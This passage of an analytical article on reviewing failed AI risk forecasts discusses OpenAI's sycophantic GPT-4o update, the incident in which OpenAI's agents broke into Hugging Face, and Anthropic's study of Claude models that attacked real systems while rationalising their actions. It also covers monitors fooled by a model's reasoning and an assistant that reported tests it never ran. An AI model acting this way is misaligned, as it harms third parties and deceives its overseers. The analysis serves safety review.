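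The two errors multiply. Suppose the redone conversations had given a rate of 2.5 per 100,000 (an invented number, because the researchers show the split for calculator hacking only as a chart). The environment would account for a factor of 35.2 ÷ 2.5, or about 14, and the changed conversations for 2.5 ÷ 1.7, or about 1.5. Multiplying 14 by 1.5 gives the full factor of 21. In the real case, most of the error also came from the environment. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed this.

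A forecast can also be accurate because its errors cancel out. If an unrealistic environment halves a rate and changed conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right, but it may fail badly next time. So it's worth separating the errors in some accurate forecasts as well.

A lab can test its simulator before a release by simulating the model already in public use and comparing the result with the real rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports this test for GPT-5.4 and warns that the estimates sometimes had "significant biases". Correcting each new forecast by the bias found in the old one would have had mixed results for GPT-5.4. The simulated rate of harassment for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 and the real rate was 56.0. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in proportion would have moved it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real 63.4. The same correction for sexual content would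 have moved the forecast from 92 to about 81, further from the real 110.

Realism is harder to achieve when a model can edit files and use other programs, because the results depend on things outside the conversation. For coding work inside OpenAI, the researchers had another AI model simulate these tools. They then showed a judge, also an AI model, one real and one simulated session and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, when the researchers gave the simulator more to work with, including the original session and a copy of the code. OpenAI reports 42.6% in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, a later model. The lower figure may only mean that the judge, also a newer model, was better at spotting simulations, but a lab shouldn't assume that a simulator that was realistic for one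 model will be realistic for the next.

### Forecasts from public conversations

People outside OpenAI cannot read its users' conversations, so they cannot run the same simulation. Sheahan and Carroll, who both worked on the original study, tested a substitute, WildChat. It is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models write the last reply in each.

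Forecasts made with WildChat were less accurate than those made with recent private conversations, but they were still useful. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, which covered three of the models, forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the private conversations. Forecasts made with WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. This is surprisingly good, given that the WildChat conversations were two or three years old, about two-thirds had no more than two messages from the user, and about 3% were only a greeting.

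WildChat conversations even elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the real one. But the results were much worse for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tool use and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll write that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all types of misalignment, so it is safer to conclude only that the public conversations are a poor guide to how models behave in this kind of work.

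Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty grew about threefold. The larger obstacle is that only the lab has the real rate needed to score an outsider's forecast from WildChat. A lab could publish the real rates in the system card for its next model, next to the forecasts from the last one.

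### Events too rare to score

Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in every 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 90% chance of containing no such case. The sample of real conversations would probably contain none either, and a forecast of zero would then score best, even though it understates the risk.

As a rule of thumb, if N conversations contain no cases, the true rate is probably below 3 in N, with 95% confidence. Finding no cases in 700,000 conversations would therefore suggest a rate below about 1 in 233,000. That limit would be excellent for a spelling mistake but too high to be useful for a catastrophe, because a billion conversations could still include more than 4,000 catastrophes. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million conversations without a case.

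Williams and colleagues forecast that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic, and this forecast has a similar limit. They assumed that their audit would catch any new behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour at the 0.003% threshold would occur about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times only about 0.5% of the time. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours, which brings the total risk of missing one to 5%. The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, so the forecast held. But the only evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was fairly common, so it might have missed a rarer or better-hidden behaviour.

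Labs can still check forecasts about things related to a catastrophe. One approach is to simulate more of the situations in which it could happen. Suppose a model can fail only when it controls a company's servers, which happens in one conversation in 1,000, and that it fails in one of every 10,000 such conversations. A million ordinary conversations would produce 0.1 failures on average, while a million of the dangerous kind would produce about 100. Dividing the failure rate in the dangerous conversations by 1,000 gives the overall rate of 1 in 10 million. This approach requires staff to know which situations to simulate, and a new model may have abilities that create dangers in situations nobody thought of.

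Forecasters can also predict milder versions of the same behaviour. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks and graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 includes disabling a monitoring system or deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Astra had 34 cases at level 3, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. Neither had any at level 4, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI can compare the level 3 forecast with what happens in real use. A low rate at level 3 suggests a low rate at level 4 only if the two have similar causes, and a model with a broader plan might deliberately avoid milder misbehaviour. OpenAI also found these cases by reading the model's reasoning, which it says has become less revealing in Astra, so part of the apparent improvement may be due to the monitor missing more cases.

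The monitor's own performance is also worth forecasting. Staff can predict how many known cases it will catch, plant them and check the result the same day. In tests for the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI's monitor gave the right severity to 21 real level 3 cases in 97.6% of attempts. The company then removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions to test how it would handle unanticipated behaviour. The monitor still rated 95% of the level 3 cases as level 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half as level 3. Human reviewers at the time mainly read cases at level 3 and above, so the monitor could have flagged a serious new behaviour at level 2 without anyone reading the case.

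## Choosing which failures to review

A lab that scores its forecasts will find more misses than its staff have time to investigate, so someone has to choose which to review. Many hospitals leave a similar choice largely to the clinicians involved, and researchers have measured how much those clinicians omit.

### What hospitals miss

The best-known comparison comes from Massachusetts General, where Codman had once worked. Surgeons and trainees there reported cases themselves for the general surgery conferences. *Identification of Surgical Complications and Deaths* (Hutter, Rowell et al., 2006) compared a year of these reports with the findings of a nurse who systematically tracked 1,439 patients, about a quarter of the total. In the conference data, 0.9% of patients died and 6.4% had complications, while the nurse found rates of 1.9% and 28.9%. About half of the deaths and three-quarters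 of the complications were never reported to the conference.

Forgetfulness can't fully explain why the conference missed cases, because a death is hard to overlook. The Hospitalist's *Deaths, Complications Missed in Meetings* breaks down the 14 missed deaths in the nurse's sample. Six patients died of their underlying disease, and the surgeons may have thought there was nothing to learn from those deaths. Seven died under other people's care, after moving to a medical ward or going home. The data on the last death were incomplete. A lab could lose cases in the same ways, though this is an inference. Staff might decide that a failed forecast was unavoidable before anyone has examined it, or the misbehaviour might appear in a product that another team runs.

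David Flum, a surgeon who commented on the study, said that the conferences were "never really intended to be a surveillance system". That is a fair defence, but it means whoever picks the cases needs a fuller list from another source. To compile one, Massachusetts General built a web-based form with standard definitions of each complication, as part of changes that cost $100,000.

Voluntary reporting can also misrepresent which problems are common. *Comparing performance of Morbidity and Mortality Conference* (Miller, Filson and colleagues, 2006) found that a urology department's conference had picked up only 47 of 347 complications. The odds of a report were about 11 times higher for circulatory problems than for urinary ones, although the estimate is very imprecise (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 54). Urologists see urinary complications often and may have stopped thinking them worth reporting.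 Lab staff could similarly stop reporting a model's lies if they see them often.

Hospitals have become better at capturing harm to patients, but they still miss too much of it. The inspector general of the US health department (OIG) studied harm to patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems missed 49% of 266 harm events, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). The equivalent figure in a 2012 report was 86%, according to TechTarget. OIG's *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events* reports that hospitals also failed to investigate some of the harm they did record.

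Systematic searches also miss things. Cifra, Jones and colleagues (2014), in *The morbidity and mortality conference as an adverse event surveillance tool*, reviewed the charts of 96 patients whom a children's intensive care conference in Baltimore had already discussed. The conference had found 131 safety events, and the chart review added 144, including many infections and medication errors. But the chart review missed 53 of the events found at the conference. The conference was better at revealing poor communication and workflow problems, and it was the only source for 40% of the diagnostic errors.

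The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many events both methods missed. The chart review found 222 events, including 78 of the conference's 131, or about 60%. If it found 60% of all events, there were about 373 in total, and both methods missed nearly 100. This calculation assumes that the methods were independent and that all events were equally easy to find, but the most serious events were more likely to turn up in both, so the true number was probably higher. A lab could make the same estimate by comparing staff reports with a search of its logs.

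### The Ottawa criteria

A fuller list of failures makes it harder to choose which to review. EMOttawa's *The Ottawa M&M Model* (2018), a guide to running mortality conferences, recommends presenting a case only if the patient was harmed or narrowly avoided harm, the outcome was preventable, and the case offers lessons about biases in thinking or problems in the system. The guide also warns against "fascinomas", rare and intriguing cases that teach little about ordinary work. It recommends presenting a missed chance to give antibiotics for early sepsis over an unusual heart condition that a doctor might see once in ten years.

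*Implementation of a structured hospital-wide morbidity and mortality rounds model* (Kwok, Calder and colleagues, 2017) describes introducing the whole model to 24 clinical groups at one hospital. The groups' median score for meeting quality rose from 12 to 20 out of 24, and they produced 45 action items, compared with none before. The score measured how well groups followed the model, including its advice on choosing cases, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The study can't show whether better selection helped patients.

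Two of the Ottawa conditions would cause trouble in a lab. Reviewers often can't tell whether a miss was preventable until they have investigated it, and hindsight bias will make many misses look preventable when they weren't. Strictly requiring a bad outcome or a close call would also exclude false alarms. The advice to leave out rare cases is sound for most of a lab's misses, but the rarest failures of an AI model could also be the most dangerous, so a lab can't exclude a failure just because it is rare.

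### Four ways to choose

The harm that follows a failed forecast depends partly on luck. The same faulty forecast might cause no damage one month and a great deal the next, so a lab that waits for damage before reviewing it misses an earlier chance to correct it. Starting with the most harmful outcomes is still the obvious method. Customers and regulators would expect it, and serious harm deserves an explanation even if the forecast was reasonable. But incident investigators will probably look at the worst cases anyway.

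Ranking failures by the size of the forecast error uses scores the lab already has, and nobody has to volunteer an embarrassing case. It also finds false alarms. However, it misses anything that wasn't in the register, and the order depends on how the lab measures error, as it did with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4. Some of the largest errors will also be due to bad luck.

Staff nominations can add cases that the register lacks, such as a warning that a manager ignored or a problem that someone fixed just in time. The hospital studies show that such reports can be incomplete, so it helps to search for cases too, as Anthropic did when it looked for further incidents in its own security tests. In *Morbidity and Mortality Conference in Emergency Medicine Residencies*, a survey of American training programmes, 85% of programmes found cases through emails from clinicians, but only 64% regularly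 reviewed deaths in the emergency department. At 40% of programmes, the senior doctor supervising the conference alone decided which cases to include. A lab should give that decision to somebody whose own forecasts are not on the list.

A random draw is the only one of the four methods that nobody can steer, and it shows what ordinary forecasts look like. But it is an inefficient way to find misses. If six of 40 forecasts missed, a random draw of five would contain none of them about 42% of the time.

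### A quarter with 40 forecasts

A mix of the four methods can cover most of these gaps. Suppose a fictional lab settles 40 forecasts in one quarter, each giving the probability of a worrying outcome:

| Forecast probability | Number of forecasts | Worrying outcomes | Expected if the forecasts were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 20% | 12 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 8 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 4 | 3 | 3.6 |

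The lab counts a result as a miss if its forecast probability was 20% or less. There were six misses, of which five were unpleasant surprises and one was a false alarm. Perfectly calibrated forecasts would produce 3.6 misses on average in such a quarter, and six or more about 14% of the time if the events were independent. The total is not alarming, though the lab may still learn from individual misses.

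Staff also nominate seven events that were not in the register. The lab has time for six full reviews and fills the places like this:

| Place reserved for | Case chosen |
|---|---|
| Most harmful outcome | Criminals used the model's voice feature to impersonate customers' relatives, and several people lost money. (The forecast gave this 20%.) |
| Largest forecast error | The model solved more than half of a private hacking test. (5%) |
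| Staff nomination | Two days before a launch, a tester discovered by chance that the fraud filter did not work in Portuguese. |
| False alarm | The lab gave a 90% chance that outsiders would publish a universal jailbreak within 90 days, and delayed a feature by six weeks. Nobody published one. |
| Success | Spam stayed rare, as forecast, but only because the feature that spammers were expected to use came out late. |
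| Urgent case | None arose, so the lab reviews its other 5% miss, a coding assistant that often reported passing tests it had never run. |

The two 5% misses have the same score. The hacking test comes first because the lab had skipped a safeguard based on that forecast, according to the register's decision field. The remaining two misses, both forecast at 20%, get no meeting but still count towards the forecasters' calibration.

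The Portuguese filter is a near miss, an event that could have done harm but didn't. A near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster, and people may find it easier to discuss. Yet hospitals seldom discuss them. In *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, François, Prate and colleagues (2016) studied 59 conferences at three French university hospitals and counted nine near misses among 766 cases. Reviewers should ask whether a planned check caught the problem or somebody was lucky. Here it was luck, so the next broken filter could easily reach customers.

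The false alarm needs an equally careful review. The delay may have given engineers time to make the model harder to jailbreak, in which case the forecast helped prevent the outcome. Or the forecasters may have overestimated how many people were trying to jailbreak it, and the lab held back a useful feature unnecessarily. If reviewers never examine such cases, forecasters will learn that only low estimates can get them into trouble.

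#### Why successes belong in the sample

To find the spam case, the lab drew ten of the 34 forecasts that hadn't missed and spent about an hour checking each. Someone outside the forecasting team asked whether the judge had applied the resolution rule correctly and whether the forecaster's reasons had turned out to be true. If five of the 34 had been right for the wrong reasons, a draw of ten would include at least one of them about 85% of the time.

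These checks also help the lab avoid false lessons. Suppose five of the six misses had relied on a single test. Reviewers who studied only the misses would probably tell forecasters to stop doing that. But if 28 of the other 34 forecasts had also relied on one, the proportions would be 83% and 82%, so relying on a single test would not explain the misses, though it might still be a bad idea. Ten random checks would find about eight such forecasts, enough to make the reviewers doubt their explanation.

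The Ottawa guide describes a hospital version of this, called "What Works" rounds, in which staff discuss cases that went well. It suggests looking for "high-five" cases and unexpected good results, and warns presenters not to turn the meeting into "bragging rounds". A random draw is better for a lab because people will naturally nominate their most impressive successes, which may be as atypical as the worst failures.

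### A warning that did not reach the right people

Quarterly selection would be too slow for some warnings. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability communicated with one another without permission, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using the unauthorised communication channel, as well as some forbidden internet access. The company opened a security incident on July 5, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, but the leaders handling it did not know about the channel or understand the significance of the agents' communication.

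OpenAI's technical report describes another missed opportunity. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and identified the agents' message channel. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. So at least two groups had seen the channel before July 5, but the leaders still didn't know what it meant. They had the affected service repaired, and hacking evaluations resumed on July 7. The agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

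The two accounts, published together, differ slightly on how serious the earlier failure was. The blog post says that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report says only that they "could have". The outside investigators can't settle the question because OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13 (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

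As with the GPT-4o testers, it is hard to judge the staff who saw the activity in May and June without knowing how often similar signs had turned out to be harmless. But the May observation was important even without hindsight, because the tests depended on an unstated forecast that the agents would stay isolated, and the team had seen that forecast fail.

The usual ways of choosing cases might not have helped. The observation had caused no known harm, so it would have ranked low for severity. If nobody had recorded the forecast about isolation, it would have had no error score. A staff nomination could have brought it to a review, but a lab that chose its cases at the end of June and met in mid-July would have discussed it only after the break-in.

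OpenAI has since begun writing rules for which behaviours staff must escalate, who must respond and who may stop a test. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A forecast review would still need to find out why people expected the isolation to hold and which other tests depend on the same assumption.

### When to start a review, and how many to hold

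A lab could start an urgent review within a week of any of these events:

- A model contributes to serious harm, whatever the forecast was.
- Someone sees evidence against an assumption that a current test or released model depends on, even if no harm has followed.
- Something happens that the register gave a chance of 1% or less.
- A measured rate falls outside the forecast's 80% range, on the same side, for two releases running. If the ranges were right and the errors independent, this would happen about 2% of the time.

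The May observation would have met the second trigger. Any employee should be able to use this trigger by sending a short report to the review coordinator. The coordinator should immediately tell the security team and everyone whose work depends on the assumption, before deciding whether the case needs a full review. Under this rule, the leaders would probably have known about the channel on July 5, although they could still have misjudged it.

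The lab should also limit itself to about six full reviews a quarter, including urgent ones. François and colleagues cite an estimate of 35 hours to investigate one hospital case. At that rate, six cases would take 210 hours, or about five weeks of one person's time, while all 40 forecasts would take 1,400 hours. A lab's cases may need more or less work than a hospital's, so the lab should adjust the limit after the first few reviews. The Ottawa guide allows 30 to 60 minutes to present and discuss each case, so a monthly meeting can reasonably cover two.

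There is little sign that reviewing more cases helps. The French conferences that planned and carried out more improvements covered a median of 15 cases a year, while the others covered 19, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The more productive conferences were more likely to analyse failures thoroughly (58% against 25%) and to build a meeting around one theme (29% against 4%). Neither difference met the study's stricter threshold for multiple comparisons, and the study measured improvements to procedures, not patients' health. Still, it makes sense to review several failed forecasts together as one case if they relied on the same test or simulator.

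When urgent cases fill the review places, the coordinator should postpone the planned reviews but keep the ten short checks, which take only about ten hours. If urgent cases exceed the limit, the lab should add reviewers rather than raise the thresholds so that fewer cases qualify.

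## Finding out why a forecast failed

People who review a failed forecast know the outcome, which the forecaster did not. This knowledge distorts their judgement even when they try to ignore it, so a careful review withholds the outcome from at least some of the reviewers.

### What knowing the outcome does

*Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, reports the classic experiment on hindsight bias. Participants read a short account of an obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Fischhoff didn't tell some participants how the event ended, and told each of the others that a particular outcome had happened, which was often false. Participants who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won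 gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% among those who weren't told an outcome and 38% among those told that the Gurkhas had won.

In another experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated how likely the outcome had seemed. Telling people at the start of a review to forget what happened is therefore unlikely to work.

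In one case from Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), a doctor decides to go ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the doctor's thinking as worse when the patient died than when the patient recovered, even though the doctor knew the same things either way. When asked, students generally said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

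Experts also judge the same decision more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases in which a patient had been harmed. They wrote a second version of each case with the same care, but made temporary injuries permanent and permanent ones temporary. Changing an injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of doctors who called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

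A bad outcome can be fair evidence against someone's reasoning, since poor reasoning fails more often than good reasoning. But the anaesthetists in Caplan's study could read what their colleague had done, so the severity of the injury added very little evidence about the quality of the care. Lab reviewers with a full record of a forecast would be in much the same position, although applying these experiments to labs is an inference.

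### Rebuilding the forecast

The review should begin with a file of records that existed on the forecast date. The register contains the probability, the reasons and the information used. Someone who will not judge the case can add test results, messages and plans from before that date. They should leave out anything written later, including summaries of earlier events.

The file should also identify who had each piece of information. If the forecaster had an important fact and misread it, the lab needs to improve its forecasting. If only another team knew the fact, as with the agents' message channel at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in, the lab needs to improve how its teams share warnings. If nobody had the fact, it matters how hard it would have been to get, because it is fair to criticise a team for skipping a two-hour test but not for failing to complete a two-year study.

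Some reviewers should then judge the file without knowing the outcome. At the fictional lab described earlier, a forecaster gave a model a 5% chance of solving more than half of a private hacking test, and the model did so. Suppose six engineers from other teams read the file. Three don't know the result, and they put the chance at 10%, 15% and 20%. The other three know it, try to ignore it, and say 40%, 50% and 60%. The first group's answers suggest that 5% was somewhat too low. Most of the gap between the two groups is probably due to hindsight. Six people can give only a rough answer, and a lab that can spare only three should withhold the result from all of them.

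Blind reviewers will guess that any file they see describes a failure, so the lab should mix in some forecasts that came true. The lab may also struggle to find anyone who hasn't heard about an important case. New employees can help, and an older AI model whose training data ends before the outcome could too, though it may not weigh evidence as a person would. If everybody knows the result, reviewers can at least explain how the opposite could have happened. Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that a similar exercise reduced hindsight bias without removing it.

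Next, the reviewers list rival explanations and what they would expect to find if each were true. The list should include at least one explanation in which the set-up caused the failure, and at least one in which a person's judgement or the model's behaviour did. The most useful tests are those whose results would differ depending on which explanation is true. Williams and colleagues ran such a test when they had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations, to separate the effect of the simulated environment from changes in what users asked. Several explanations usually fit after the event, so without such a test reviewers will tend to settle on the one that sounds best.

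### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's review of its sycophantic GPT-4o update is useful for practice because the company described what it knew before the launch. Reviewers can sort each part of the failure into one of three types. In a failure of question, nobody asks about the thing that matters. In a failure of measurement, somebody asks but uses a test that cannot give the right answer. In a failure of weighing, decision-makers have the evidence but give it too much or too little weight.

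| What happened before the launch | Failure of | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The standard tests looked good. | Measurement | They covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, but not deeply enough to catch sycophancy. |
| Users in a small trial liked the update. | Measurement | People often enjoy flattery, so their approval could not separate a better model from a more flattering one. |
| Expert testers felt that something was slightly off but did not name sycophancy. | Question | Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for it, and some were more concerned about tone and style. |
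| No launch test measured sycophancy. | Question | Staff had discussed the risk, but the launch process did not require an answer. |
| OpenAI launched the update anyway. | Weighing | Managers gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease. |

There was another reason the user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added a reward to the model's training based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give ChatGPT's answers, and the trial results it examined included the same kind of rating. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups will probably earn them, so the trial was only partly an independent check on the training.

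A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how useful a vague remark could be. Suppose 10% of updates have a serious personality flaw, and testers feel that something is off in 60% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. When testers say something feels off, the chance of a flaw is 25%. If flawed updates please users as often as sound ones do, a successful trial leaves that 25% unchanged. Delaying the launch would then be worthwhile if a bad launch did more than four times as much harm as a delay, provided the delay would reveal the flaw. If testers felt uneasy about every update, their remarks would not help identify the flawed ones.

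A sycophancy test alone might not have stopped the launch. At the time, OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mostly to track progress, and the tests that could block a launch mainly concerned direct harm by malicious users. A bad sycophancy score could have been treated as one more worrying result among many good ones. OpenAI had also implicitly forecast that the update would be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance.

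OpenAI's early assessment was that the model became sycophantic because several changes, including the new reward and better use of memory and fresh data, had each looked beneficial but did harm in combination. Together they may have weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. A lab could test this by training versions with different combinations of the changes. Testing the three named here would take eight versions, including one with none of them. If the explanation is right, sycophancy will jump only in versions with more than one change. OpenAI reported no such experiment, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

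#### What came of the promised changes

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, included some. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5, which could make the results look too good if the tests used a similar score. Still, the company was now measuring sycophancy in real use. The later simulation study by Williams and colleagues also forecast how often GPT-5.4 would encourage emotional dependence, a related problem.

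OpenAI's promise to block a launch because of testers' impressions, even when user trials look good, is much harder to check. Outsiders see the launches that go ahead but rarely hear about the ones that don't, so they can't tell whether OpenAI has ever blocked one for this reason. The company could easily check by listing every update that testers objected to, what managers decided and how the update turned out.

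### Anthropic changes its explanation

Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity incidents shows how testing a diagnosis can change it. In each incident, the company had given a Claude model a hacking exercise and told it it had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, and the model broke into real systems. Two expectations had failed, one about whether the tests were isolated and the other about how the models would behave if they weren't.

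On 30 July 2026, a week after it began looking, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The evidence seemed good. The prompt was false, the company and the outside firm that built the exercises had misunderstood each other, and the models' written reasoning often described the real internet as a simulation. The newest of the three models had stopped when it recognised that a target was real, which Anthropic took as grounds for cautious optimism.

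By the end of August, Anthropic's diagnosis had changed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified a security failure and two problems in the models, though the company still had several open questions. On 9 September, Anthropic published a fuller analysis, which concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The company also admitted that what Claude wrote did not justify the strong claims it had made in July about what Claude believed.

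#### How the company tested the July explanation

If a false prompt had simply fooled the models, they should have struggled to recognise the real internet and should have stopped once they recognised it. Anthropic tested this most thoroughly on Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident.

Researchers took the tool results Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original model had clearly drawn that conclusion at only about 1% of its steps. This gap doesn't prove bias. The original had read a prompt denying internet access, which the copies had not seen, and it would be reasonable to discount some evidence after reading it. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether each result looked real, while at 27% of its steps the original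 hadn't addressed the question.

A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers reran the model from just before it committed to its plan, after editing the record to make the internet look more obviously real. Mythos 5 then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. So a mistaken belief cannot be the whole explanation. Stating unambiguously that the system was live stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of reruns the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

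They also tested whether the model continued partly because it had already started. The model stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded of the exercise's limits immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

The other models behaved differently, which a single explanation for all the incidents would have hidden. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, and had generally assumed that it was allowed to attack whatever it could reach. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, but telling it that it lacked permission did. A notice on the target's system forbidding access reduced the rate at which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the user reduced it to zero.

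The experiments also weakened July's most hopeful evidence, which was that the newest model had stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Crediting it with good judgement because it stopped once looks a lot like outcome bias. The model might still have stopped later in the reruns. If it had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 200 actions about 68% of the time. The chance would be lower if a run that continues once tends to keep continuing, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

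#### Why the model's own account was poor evidence

In July, investigators relied heavily on the models' written reasoning. Later they interrupted reruns of the Mythos 5 incident to ask the model whether its actions might do real harm. It acknowledged that they might 13% of the time when asked normally, and 27% of the time when researchers described the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity for doubts missing from its written reasoning, but found only weak signs of them.

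The same reasoning could mislead a monitoring system. One of Anthropic's AI monitors, which checks records after a run has ended, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Similarly, one human reviewer could read what a forecaster or model did before reading the explanation, while another reads the full record, and the two could then compare conclusions.

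Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This trust is defensible as long as investigators treat the reasoning and answers as claims to check against other evidence.

### Why blaming the system can be premature

"The process failed" is a claim about causes, so it needs as much evidence as a claim that somebody was careless, even though reviewers may think it more cautious because it accuses nobody. It can also end an investigation too early. If Anthropic had stopped investigating in July, it would have sealed its test environments and had much less reason to examine the recklessness of its models.

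The July judgement was understandable. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an article on how to investigate alarming behaviour by AI models, points out that a bad action alone does not prove misalignment, and that closer study has mostly found benign explanations. An investigator with little time could reasonably have started from that record. The company also wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, and said that its understanding might change. A blind reviewer with only the July evidence might well have agreed that an operational failure was likely, but would have had less reason to be confident about what the models believed.

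The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) added more evidence within days, reporting on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, so an accidental connection could not explain what it did. In a follow-up article, AISI (2026) says it investigated how the model's behaviour had contributed, alongside its work on security. It argues that a test environment should prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

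Separating operational causes from alignment causes avoids an argument about which matters more. Anthropic thinks its incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, and they also would not have happened if the models had stopped at the first good sign that a target was real. When a failure needs two conditions, removing either one prevents it, so it makes no sense to call the failure 70% operational and 30% alignment. Reviewers should name and fix both causes.

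### Looking for more cases

One incident rarely provides enough evidence to choose between explanations, so Anthropic searched for other incidents. The first search covered the records of about 141,000 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic was in a hurry and relied on an AI agent, and the search missed a set of runs that also had access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records for METR, which has since agreed to investigate independently. The missed runs included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

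Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Finding the four known cases again is a useful check, but the sample is small. A search that catches only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than unknown ones, since earlier searches had already found them. Claude did the second stage and might have accepted the same excuses that misled the monitor. A lab could estimate what share of incidents the search catches by planting a few hundred artificial cases of varying difficulty and counting how many it finds.

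The researchers also built new simulations in which a hacking exercise had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but worse than the older Opus 4.7 (22%), which had attacked a real company, and the released version of Opus 4.6 (21%).

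Anthropic warns against taking these percentages literally, because an AI system was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour and nobody knows how often such impossible tasks occur in ordinary use. The newer models took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly written that the environment was fake. A simulation therefore can't easily show what a model would do if it wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet.

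The ranking of the models depends on the test. Anthropic's commentary describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to try to break out of a restricted environment in simulations that tempted models to do so during ordinary coding work. But the company's chart puts it at 59%, below the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 70%. Mythos 5 may be unusually prone to some kinds of recklessness and fairly typical in others.

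### The root cause that nobody found

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5's biased reasoning came from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks. If training had rewarded biased reasoning, it should have become more common as training went on. Researchers found mild forms of it in 3.4% of the model's training attempts early on and 2.0% late on, which is evidence against that explanation. They could not find a single root cause.

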